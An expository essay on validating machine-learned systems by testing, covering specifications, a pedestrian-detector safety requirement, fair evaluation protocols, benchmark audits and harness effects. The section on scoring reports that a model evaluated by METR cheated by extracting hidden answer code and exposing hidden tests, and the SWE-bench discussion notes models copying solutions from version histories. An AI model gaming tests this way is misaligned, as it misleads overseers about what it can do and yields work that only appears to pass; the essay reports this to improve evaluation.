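# Validating machine learning by testing: fair evaluation protocols and what their results show about safety

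## Why validation relies on data when examples replace a specification

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules the program must follow. Developers collect examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs largely match the examples. The model may find pedestrians in camera images or signs of cancer in medical scans. Before it helps drive a car or examine patients, someone has to judge whether it is good enough, and much of the evidence comes from running it on data and counting its mistakes.

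Instructions determine what a classical algorithm does, while data determine what a learned one does, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries. An engineer can compare instructions line by line with a written description, but she cannot work out from a hundred thousand photographs what a model trained on them will do with the next one, so validating the model relies heavily on testing it.

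### Testing against a written requirement

In engineering, verification checks that a system conforms to a written specification, while validation gathers evidence that the system meets the needs and safety requirements of its intended use. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on software products that contain learned models, illustrates the difference with a function that takes a date and returns the next one. The specification names the Gregorian calendar, so a tester can enter 28 February 2023 and expect 1 March. If the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the function would conform to its specification and pass every such test but still be useless, because the specification was wrong.

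Safety-critical industries have built their procedures around written requirements. For road vehicles the main standard is ISO 26262, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes its process. Engineers begin with hazards, which are vehicle states or events that can lead to a crash, such as following another car too closely. They rate the risk of each hazard and set a safety goal to reduce it. They then refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on hardware and software. The risk rating passes down with the requirements and determines how rigorously the team must work, including which of 83 listed software methods it should apply. At each level, engineers verify the more detailed description against the one above it. Once the code is written, they test it against the same requirements, so that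 an assessor can trace any part of the program back to the hazard it helps control.

When a program has a specification, a failed test means that either the test is wrong or the program contains a fault. If the program is at fault, a programmer steps through the code, finds the instruction responsible, corrects it and runs the test again. Kästner points out that nobody would accept a date function that gets 99 per cent of dates right. A wrong output counts as a bug even if a company decides that it is not worth fixing.

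According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 relies mainly on the premise that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, rather than on measuring how often software fails. That premise depends on having a complete specification to which developers can apply this rigour.

### What labelled examples change

Salay and Czarnecki try to write a rule for recognising a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair does not fit this description, nor does someone whose head is hidden behind a van. They also propose a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, which rules out some objects but not others, such as dustbins. Adding more conditions would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. The rule also faces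 what they call the grounding problem, because "leg" and "head" need definitions in terms of pixels too, and those are no easier to write than the definition of "pedestrian".

Developers therefore specify what the system should do by labelled examples, here a large set of street images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A complete specification would fix exactly one acceptable output for every legal input, including those nobody has thought of, but a set of *N* labelled images fixes the output for only *N* inputs. Safety depends on what the model does with other images, where its output is a generalisation by the training algorithm and no document states whether that generalisation is right. Developers cannot check it by measuring how well the model fits the training images, because training pushes the model to agree with those images whether or not it works on others.

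Without a specification, a single wrong answer is not enough reason to reject a model. Kästner gives the example of a model that looks for cancer in radiology images. No one would write one test per patient and reject the model at the first failure, since a model that is right in 90 per cent of cases might be rather good, depending on how physicians use it. He recommends dropping the words "bug" and "correct" for learned models and asking how well the model fits its task. Developers also have no faulty line of code to repair, because the error arises from many numerical parameters acting together. They can add similar images and train again, but Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, warn that retraining after a small change alters the entire model. Retraining a model to recognise pedestrians with umbrellas may make it less accurate on cyclists,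 which developers can discover only by testing again.

Salay and Czarnecki are stricter about individual errors, and read ISO 26262 as making each failure on the test set serious, whatever the risk rating. The standard allows a very low failure rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random physical breakdowns, whereas programmers can remove every software error on an input they already know about. A learned detector fits neither category well because it is software that its developers expect to fail sometimes. In practice the two positions are compatible. Engineers can use the failure rate to decide whether the detector is acceptable and still examine each failure, because ten misses that all involve wheelchairs call for a different response from ten unrelated ones.

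Engineers need to examine passed tests as well as failed ones. Kästner describes cancer models that learned to use the scanner's identification number, which is embedded in the image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to be moved, and those patients have cancer more often, so the number predicts the diagnosis. Such a model can score well on test data while relying little on the tumours themselves. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a new requirement that engineers establish why a test passed or failed.

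Testers also need to know the right answer. They can work out the correct next day for any date, but they have a correct answer for a street image only if someone has labelled it. A test fleet may record a million frames in a week, and testers cannot count a model's mistakes on those frames until annotators have worked through them. Labels can also be wrong, so *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) includes requirements for them. Annotators must label every pedestrian, and each box must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a dark doorway and the detector misses the same person, the test records no error.

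### How much of the conventional process survives

Salay and Czarnecki checked each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 to see which methods still work for a learned component. They scored the verification and testing methods separately, giving methods that the standard highly recommends twice the weight of those it merely recommends, and averaged over the four risk levels. They focused on two obstacles: the lack of a specification, and people's inability to read a model such as a neural network and understand how it produces its outputs.

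| Condition | Share of verification methods still usable | Share of testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

If a model is uninterpretable, almost all of the standard's testing methods still apply, but three quarters of its verification methods do not, since inspections and walk-throughs require people to understand what they are reviewing. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each category no longer apply. These scores describe the 2011 edition of the standard, and they count methods, which is a rough proxy for assurance. They also leave out the combination that matters most for perception, a neural network without a complete specification. Both obstacles apply to such a network, so it can hardly use more than a quarter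 of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods.

The proposed remedy is to keep as much of the written requirement as possible. A team should first ask whether it needs machine learning at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is hard to specify completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be fully specified, and programmers can meet it with radar or laser sensors and conventional signal processing. Where learning is unavoidable, the team writes the strongest partial specification it can, along with a data specification that states which conditions the data set must cover and gives extra weight to the dangerous ones. The data specification has no counterpart in the older process, and it shifts part of the burden of proof from the program to the collection of examples.

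Kuwajima and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They list four gaps in learned models, which lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness (a slight change in the input can change the output drastically). They then checked each of the 366 basic measurements in SQuaRE, a family of international standards for measuring software quality, against each gap. Of the 1,464 combinations, only 20 were affected.

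The 20 affected measurements are few, but they include those on which a claim of safety would rest. One is functional correctness, which SQuaRE defines as *X* = 1 − *A*/*B*, where *A* is the number of incorrect functions and *B* the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, *B* has no definite value because nobody can say whether recognising a child with an umbrella is a separate function. *A* is also uncertain because an answer may change when the image changes slightly. Counts of failures during operation are also affected, because rare cases may never turn up in the time available.

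### Is a learned model an implementation or a specification?

Kästner draws a more radical conclusion from the missing specification, placing machine learning closer to requirements engineering than to coding. In ordinary projects, requirements engineers interview users, weigh conflicting wishes and legal constraints, and generalise from what they have heard to a specification, which programmers then implement. Training a model also generalises from particular observations to a rule. One can regard the trained model itself as the specification, derived from data. The service that runs the model still has to be implemented, but tools generate most of it. On this view, evaluating a model is validation, because there is no prior document for it to conform to.

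*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) defends the older practice of writing requirements before collecting data. It argues that unintended behaviour violates some requirement, which developers may well know before they collect any data. It therefore proposes that developers write the requirements first, use them to construct the data set, and verify both the data and the model against them. They can revise the requirements when development brings surprises.

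What testers do depends on whether they regard the model as an implementation or a specification. A tester who regards it as an implementation derives test cases from stated properties. For example, moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in the image must not change the classification, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), where *I* is the image, *g* the shift and *F* the detector. Such a test can run on unlabelled images because the tester only needs the two answers to agree. A tester who regards the model as a specification worries first about where the examples came from. Leaving wheelchair users out of the data set is like forgetting to interview them when gathering requirements. A failed test may then lead the team to revisit its original question, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle should count as a pedestrian.

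Neither view is complete. A detector could satisfy every property anyone has written down and still overlook people, because those properties do not fully define "pedestrian". Kästner acknowledges that his analogy is limited, since a customer can read a requirements document and object to it, but hardly anyone can read a neural network. Validating a learned model therefore depends on observed behaviour, and so on test data, far more than validating a written specification does.

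Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design specification. They want the parties to a contract to agree on the test data at the start of development. Scoring a model on those data then becomes close to verification. Validation becomes the harder task of checking whether the test data describe the world in which the system will work. Researchers have not settled on a method. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning*, a conference paper from August 2026, still starts from the need for a systematic process.

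### Three kinds of data and an operating domain

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. The training algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's parameters. Developers use the development data to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as the size of the network. They reserve the test data for judging the finished model on examples not used to build it. Much of the literature calls the development data "validation data", an unfortunate name because developers use it to select a model, not to validate a system in the sense used here. The separation matters because a model can overfit, meaning it captures incidental details of the examples it was built from.

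Developers commonly split one pool of recordings at random into training, validation and test sets. Kuwajima and colleagues object that this makes the test data resemble the training data, and that it remains unknown how either relates to real operation. They want developers to describe the intended environment first and then collect test data that match it.

Such a description is the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work. Vehicle standards call it the operational design domain and include geography, time of day, weather and road features. Gauerhof and colleagues restrict theirs to British roads in daylight, in variable weather. A narrow domain shortens the list of situations that testers have to cover, but the manufacturer must ensure that the car does not drive itself outside the boundary. Drawing the boundary is difficult even for cars, because roads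 and road users vary so much. For large language models, which developers train on an enormous range of text, Kästner observes that it is increasingly hard to imagine anything outside the training distribution.

### From a hazard to a requirement for a pedestrian detector

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do, under which conditions, and how often it may fail. The running example is a camera-based detector that may miss at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters at a distance of 50 metres. The car drives itself in town at up to 60 kilometres per hour, by day and night, in fine weather and rain, but not in snow.

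The derivation starts with the vehicle, and its first steps follow Gauerhof and colleagues. The hazard is that the car drives onto a crossing while someone is on it, so the vehicle-level requirement is that the car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would apply equally to a car with hand-written software. Engineers then work out what each component must contribute. The car needs time to brake, so the detector must identify the pedestrian early enough.

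Gauerhof and colleagues set the distance at 50 metres, assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 kilometres per hour each second. This distance is more generous than their description suggests. Braking at that constant rate, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres. The other 25 metres give the system about one and a half seconds at full speed to reach a decision, which is a sensible margin.

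They add two details that make the requirement testable. A pedestrian counts as close to the crossing if within one metre of it, and the detector must place the person within 50 centimetres of the true position. They also allow the detector to miss a given pedestrian in no more than one of every five video frames. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because a pedestrian in a dark coat in the rain is still hard to see in the next frame. The probability of five misses in a row therefore cannot be calculated as 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. For this reason, the requirement used here is stated in encounters rather than frames. An encounter is one approach of the car to one pedestrian on or close to a crossing, and the detector misses it if it has not reported the person by the time the car is 50 metres away.

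The permitted rate comes from the vehicle-level risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk assessment allows the car to fail to stop in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and that a separate emergency brake, triggered by radar, stops the car in 99 of every 100 encounters that the detector misses. The detector may then miss *p* encounters in such a way that

*p* × 1/100 ≤ 1/100,000, which gives *p* ≤ 1/1,000.

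The figure for the emergency brake has to hold in the encounters where the detector has failed. If heavy rain impairs both the camera and the radar, a good average result for the brake proves little, and the detector must be allowed fewer misses. The car also needs a requirement against braking without cause, since a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one.

Validation also needs an operational profile, which gives how often each condition in the operating domain occurs in use. Kuwajima and colleagues give an example for driving in which 40 per cent of the data is from fine weather by day, 30 per cent from fine weather at night, 20 per cent from rain by day and 10 per cent from rain at night. The table applies these shares to encounters, combines them with invented miss rates, and compares the result with the result for a town where rainy nights are more common.

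| Condition | Misses per 1,000 encounters | Share of encounters, first town | Share of encounters, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 0.2 | 40% | 30% |
| Fine, night | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Rain, day | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| Rain, night | 5.0 | 10% | 20% |
| **All encounters** | | **0.93 misses per 1,000** | **1.41 misses per 1,000** |

The overall failure rate is the sum of the rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share. The same detector therefore meets the requirement in the first town but not in the second. Even in the first town, more than half of its misses happen on rainy nights, when it misses one pedestrian in 200. Kuwajima and colleagues propose setting a separate performance target for each condition, which would expose that weakness. The requirement here limits the average over the operational profile, so a test result can support the claim that the detector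 meets it only if the conditions have the same shares in the test as on the road, or the testers correct for the difference.

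## What a fair evaluation protocol must guarantee

An evaluation protocol is the set of rules, fixed in advance, for choosing test cases, running the system, scoring it and deciding whether it passes. It is fair if neither the developer nor the assessor can bias the result, and if the result is relevant to the stated requirement. A protocol can meet one of these conditions without the other. If an honest laboratory tests the pedestrian detector on recordings that it keeps secret, but all of them were made on sunny days, nobody can bias the result, yet the manufacturer learns nothing about rainy nights. The test is relevant but easy to bias if the manufacturer records the right mix of weather and decides afterwards which recordings to count.

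Engineers can bias results without being dishonest. They tend to examine failures more closely than passes, so they find reasons to excuse some failures, such as a smeared lens or a doubtful label, and rarely notice lucky passes. Writing the rules down before anyone sees a result removes most of the freedom to excuse failures selectively. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from public institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends a strict version of this called preregistration. Evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working on the model.

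### The claim, the metric and the pass mark

A protocol starts with a written claim that the result should support. For the detector, the claim is that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, averaged over the operational profile. Without a written claim, a team can test whatever is convenient and then describe the result as evidence of safety.

Careful work later in an evaluation cannot fix mistakes in deciding what to measure and why. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, examined whether language models steer homebuyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that its highest-stakes choices were what to measure and why. The International Network adds that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift towards measuring what a machine can score easily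 rather than what they wanted to know.

The metric is the quantity that testers calculate from the system's answers, and it has to measure the same thing as the requirement. Suppose that a detector misses 5 per cent of video frames, and that the camera records ten frames of each pedestrian before the car comes within 50 metres. The detector misses the encounter only if it misses the person in all ten. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of that is

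0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1/10,000,000,000,000, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

If the detector sees a given person either in every frame or in none, the probability of missing that person entirely is 5 per cent. Both detectors score 95 per cent per frame, but one is far better than required and the other misses people fifty times more often than the requirement allows. Engineers therefore cannot use the per-frame score to establish whether a detector meets a per-encounter requirement.

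Even slight clustering of missed frames is enough to break the requirement. In 1,000 encounters, the detector processes 10,000 frames and misses the pedestrian in 500 of them. A single encounter in which it misses all ten frames uses up the allowance of 1 in 1,000, although it accounts for only 2 per cent of the missed frames. Testers therefore have to score whole encounters rather than single frames, so annotators must follow each pedestrian from frame to frame.

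Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 language models, points out that an accuracy figure does not show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run. Developers can work on consistent weak spots or keep the model away from them, but they can do neither when failures are unpredictable. The Princeton researchers therefore run every task five times.

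A protocol that runs a test several times must also state beforehand how the results will be combined, because an assessor who chooses the rule after seeing them can make the same model look excellent or poor. Suppose a model succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent. Given three attempts, it succeeds at least once 97 per cent of the time, in a majority of attempts 78 per cent of the time, and in all three 34 per cent of the time. Each figure is legitimate for some purpose. A programmer who can check several suggestions and keep the best one may care about the 97 per cent, whereas a company that lets the model act unsupervised should care about the 34 per cent.

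One metric is seldom enough. The detector's protocol also needs a limit on false alarms. Averages can hide differences in severity, and the Princeton researchers note that ordinary accuracy counts an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted production database.

The pass mark is the result that counts as good enough. If the team sets it after seeing the score, almost any detector can pass. The protocol should also specify which number must meet the mark. In the second town of the earlier example, the detector misses 1.41 encounters per 1,000, which breaks the requirement, but in a test of 1,000 encounters it would miss at most one about 59 per cent of the time. The mark should therefore apply to a confidence bound, a value that the true failure rate does not exceed at a stated level of statistical confidence. The test must be large enough for that bound to be useful.

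### Choosing the cases and checking the answers

The rules for selecting cases must cover exclusions as well as inclusions, so that no one can make the test easier than real driving. In the second town, rainy nights supply 20 per cent of encounters and most of the misses. If the testers discard three-fifths of the rainy-night recordings because drops on the lens have spoilt the picture, the measured rate falls from 1.41 misses per 1,000 encounters to 0.92, and the detector passes. Each exclusion looks reasonable, but drops will also form on the lens when the car is in use. The protocol should list the permitted grounds for exclusion, and someone who does not know how the detector performed should apply them.

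Developers should also have no access to the test cases before the final assessment, because they could fit the system to them, knowingly or not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on this principle in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST supplies exclusive data for grading models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first participants are large vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

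Testers then need correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. Two audits by OpenAI show how badly faulty answers can distort a respected test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and writes a correction. Hidden software tests then check whether the correction works, so they serve as the correct answers, as labels do for the detector.

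OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description did not specify. A further 5.1 per cent had other defects.

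The 59.4 per cent applies to the problems that the model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. But the best models already scored 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests may explain most of what was left between them and a perfect score. Progress had slowed, and an observer could easily have concluded that the models were reaching a limit when the benchmark was. The audit also had a blind spot, because engineers who review only failures will not find the tests that let wrong solutions pass. (OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which is a separate problem.)

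OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, were broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

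This audit also looked for tests that are too lenient. The engineers named low coverage, which can let an incomplete correction pass, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1 per cent. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. The leading model's pass rate of 80.3 per cent amounts to about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 that OpenAI considers broken, which suggests that undeserved passes matter. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

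Label errors do more damage when the requirement is strict. Suppose a pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most ten people in a test of 10,000 encounters. If annotators have marked 20 figures on advertising posters as pedestrians, and the detector rightly ignores them, it fails with 20 recorded misses even though it missed no one. Two annotators should therefore label each encounter independently, without seeing the detector's output, and a third should settle disagreements. Assessors should recheck a sample of the passes as well as the failures, since otherwise they will correct only the errors that count against the system.

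Errors in the answer key distort some metrics more than others. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. A model that was confident and right looked overconfident whenever the answer key was wrong. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every model's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

### Running the system under stated conditions

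A test result describes a system in a particular set-up. The detector might process every frame on a powerful laboratory computer but skip frames on the cheaper chip in the car. Testers who do not specify the camera, chip and frame rate may measure a different system from the one people will drive.

With language models, much of the set-up is software. A harness is the program that presents a task to the model, carries out its chosen actions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

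The harnesses differ in memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this hardly affects the comparison. At the highest setting, the model scores 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scores 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

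OpenAI had made the case for such memory features two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when OpenAI's engineers turned on the two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also discarded the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products do neither, so the company argued that the low scores partly reflected an unrealistic test.

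ARC Prize now reports both results, since each supports a different claim. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. A company choosing a product that includes those features has good reason to prefer the Provider Adapter score, but it cannot compare scores across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds that only the older model's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, the new model scored about eight times as much as the old one, not thirteen times.

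The International Network sensibly says that evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but may adapt their prompts to each model when they want to measure the most it can do. Adapting prompts can bias the result, because the best score from fifty prompts is partly luck. The Network therefore tells evaluators to divide their items into separate sets, with a handful for exploration, another 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final run. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the number of items in each set matters more.

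### Deciding what counts as a success

Scoring rules must specify in advance how to count outcomes that are not clearly right or wrong. For example, the detector might report a pedestrian two metres from where she is standing, or its software might crash halfway through an encounter. Both should count as misses, because the car could not be relied on to stop for her in either case.

The non-profit evaluator METR faced an extreme version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it built submissions that exposed the hidden tests. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three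 rules for treating the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. Long tasks strongly influence the estimate, but the suite has few of them. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks.

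None of the rules is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure, because a program that merely fools its tests is useless. It is harder to choose a rule for measuring what the model is capable of, since cheating on a task does not show that the model was unable to solve it. METR had a standard rule before this evaluation, which is a reason not to suspect that the 11.3-hour figure was picked for effect. METR still did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

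Many evaluators now use a language model to judge open-ended answers because human judges are too slow and expensive. The model can also make mistakes, so the International Network advises evaluators to compare its scores with human ones on a representative sample. NFHA found human checks indispensable in its housing evaluation, where staff who read the raw data discovered invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A company may also withdraw a judge model, and evaluators then can't score new systems in quite the same way as earlier ones.

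### Freezing the version and choosing the assessor

Before the final run, the assessor should freeze the system and record its exact version, including the settings around the model. For example, a detector typically gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold above which the car reacts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the team can adjust it between the test for missed pedestrians and the test for needless braking, the detector may pass the first with a low threshold and the second with a high one, even though no single version passes both. Retraining between the tests is a more serious form of the same problem.

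Evaluators who access a model through a company's servers have less control over how it runs. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths, or in a compressed form that performs worse. It tells evaluators to record the version, provider and all settings, keep complete logs, and investigate if early results differ substantially from published ones.

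The assessor should be chosen so that the party with the most to gain does not make the remaining judgement calls. Paying an outside organisation does not guarantee this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the pedestrian detector, a manufacturer's contract with a test laboratory should therefore say that the laboratory chooses the test cases and may publish a failing result.

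OpenAI's criticisms of benchmarks deserve the same scrutiny, because a developer benefits when the tasks its models fail turn out to be broken and when a harness that raises its scores becomes the accepted one. The developer's findings can still be credible if someone without that interest can repeat the work. OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and ARC Prize ran Astra itself instead of relying on OpenAI's measurements.

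### Reporting the uncertainty

The report should let a reader reconstruct how the assessor got from the claim to the verdict. For the detector, it would give the number of encounters and misses in each condition, every exclusion with its reason, how often annotators disagreed, and the confidence bound. It should also mention abandoned runs and alternative settings, since the final score is weaker evidence if it is the best of many.

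A margin of error only makes sense if the report states which quantity it describes. A score on 500 fixed questions may be exact for those questions but uncertain as an estimate of performance on similar ones. NIST calls performance on the wider set of similar questions generalized accuracy, and proposes estimating it with a statistical model that also shows the difficulty of each question and how much each source of variation contributes. In NIST's tests on 22 language models and three common benchmarks, this method often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

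Even a well-calculated interval covers only the kinds of error its author modelled. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours allows for chance variation under one scoring rule, but the estimate under another rule is over 270 hours. When a result depends this heavily on a debatable choice, the assessor should report it under each plausible option, as METR did.

### What official guidance requires

Official guidance covers most of these steps, but no single document covers them all. The most detailed document on data splits, automated judges and record-keeping is the one the International Network's institutes completed in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This document deals mainly with automated tests of language models' capabilities, and doesn't cover interpreting results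 or testing how models tend to behave. It explains how to choose a metric but not how to set a pass mark, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no basis for calling a model safe enough.

The Network built on AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft for public comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as voluntary guidance in three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft treats the number of repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NFHA wanted explicit tests for discrimination in fields such as housing and lending.

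NIST has since opened consultations on two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build an assessment suited to their own aims. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) concerns how much an AI system adds to what its user could do without it, and is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that also became part of the name of NIST's evaluation centre in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

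ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, is narrower and more mathematical. It sets out performance metrics, significance tests and reporting rules for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. It also deals with the quality of the reference labels and with leaks between training and test data. An assessor could use it to score the detector's decision on each image, but would still have to work out a metric for whole encounters.

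The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force, and it is clearest about the thresholds for passing a test. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to test it before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds and, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 9 therefore prevents providers from changing the thresholds after the test, but they can still set lenient ones beforehand.

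These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 9 will not directly bind the maker of the pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle approval rules. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules.

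## The view that a random sample of the operating domain is enough

A manufacturer can follow every rule of a fair protocol without knowing how many encounters to test or where to find them. One view is that testers can settle both questions as opinion pollsters do, by drawing a random sample. They take encounters from real driving, count the misses and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. They do not need to understand the neural network, just as pollsters do not need to know why people vote as they do.

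Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give this idea a precise form for self-driving cars. They consider every concrete situation that a car could meet in its operating domain, each with its probability of occurring in use, Op(*x*). The car fails in some of these situations and copes with the others. Its failure rate is the total probability of the situations in which it fails:

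*θ* = Σ Op(*x*), summed over every situation *x* that causes a failure.

The definition does not refer to how the car works. Even if no engineer could describe the pattern of failing situations, a random draw lands on one of them with probability *θ*, so the tester can estimate *θ* by drawing situations and counting the failures.

Random tests also trigger each fault about as often as users will. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester who hunts for faults may spend months on such faults. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, but they add very little to the failure rate.

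### From a clean result to a bound

Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses a randomly drawn encounter. It gets through one encounter without a miss with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 gets through 100 encounters without a miss 90 per cent of the time, so a clean result on 100 encounters says little. It gets through 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time. The tester can make the test long enough that such a detector would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

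(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

She therefore needs 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. A detector with a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would be even less likely to pass, so passing supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than that.

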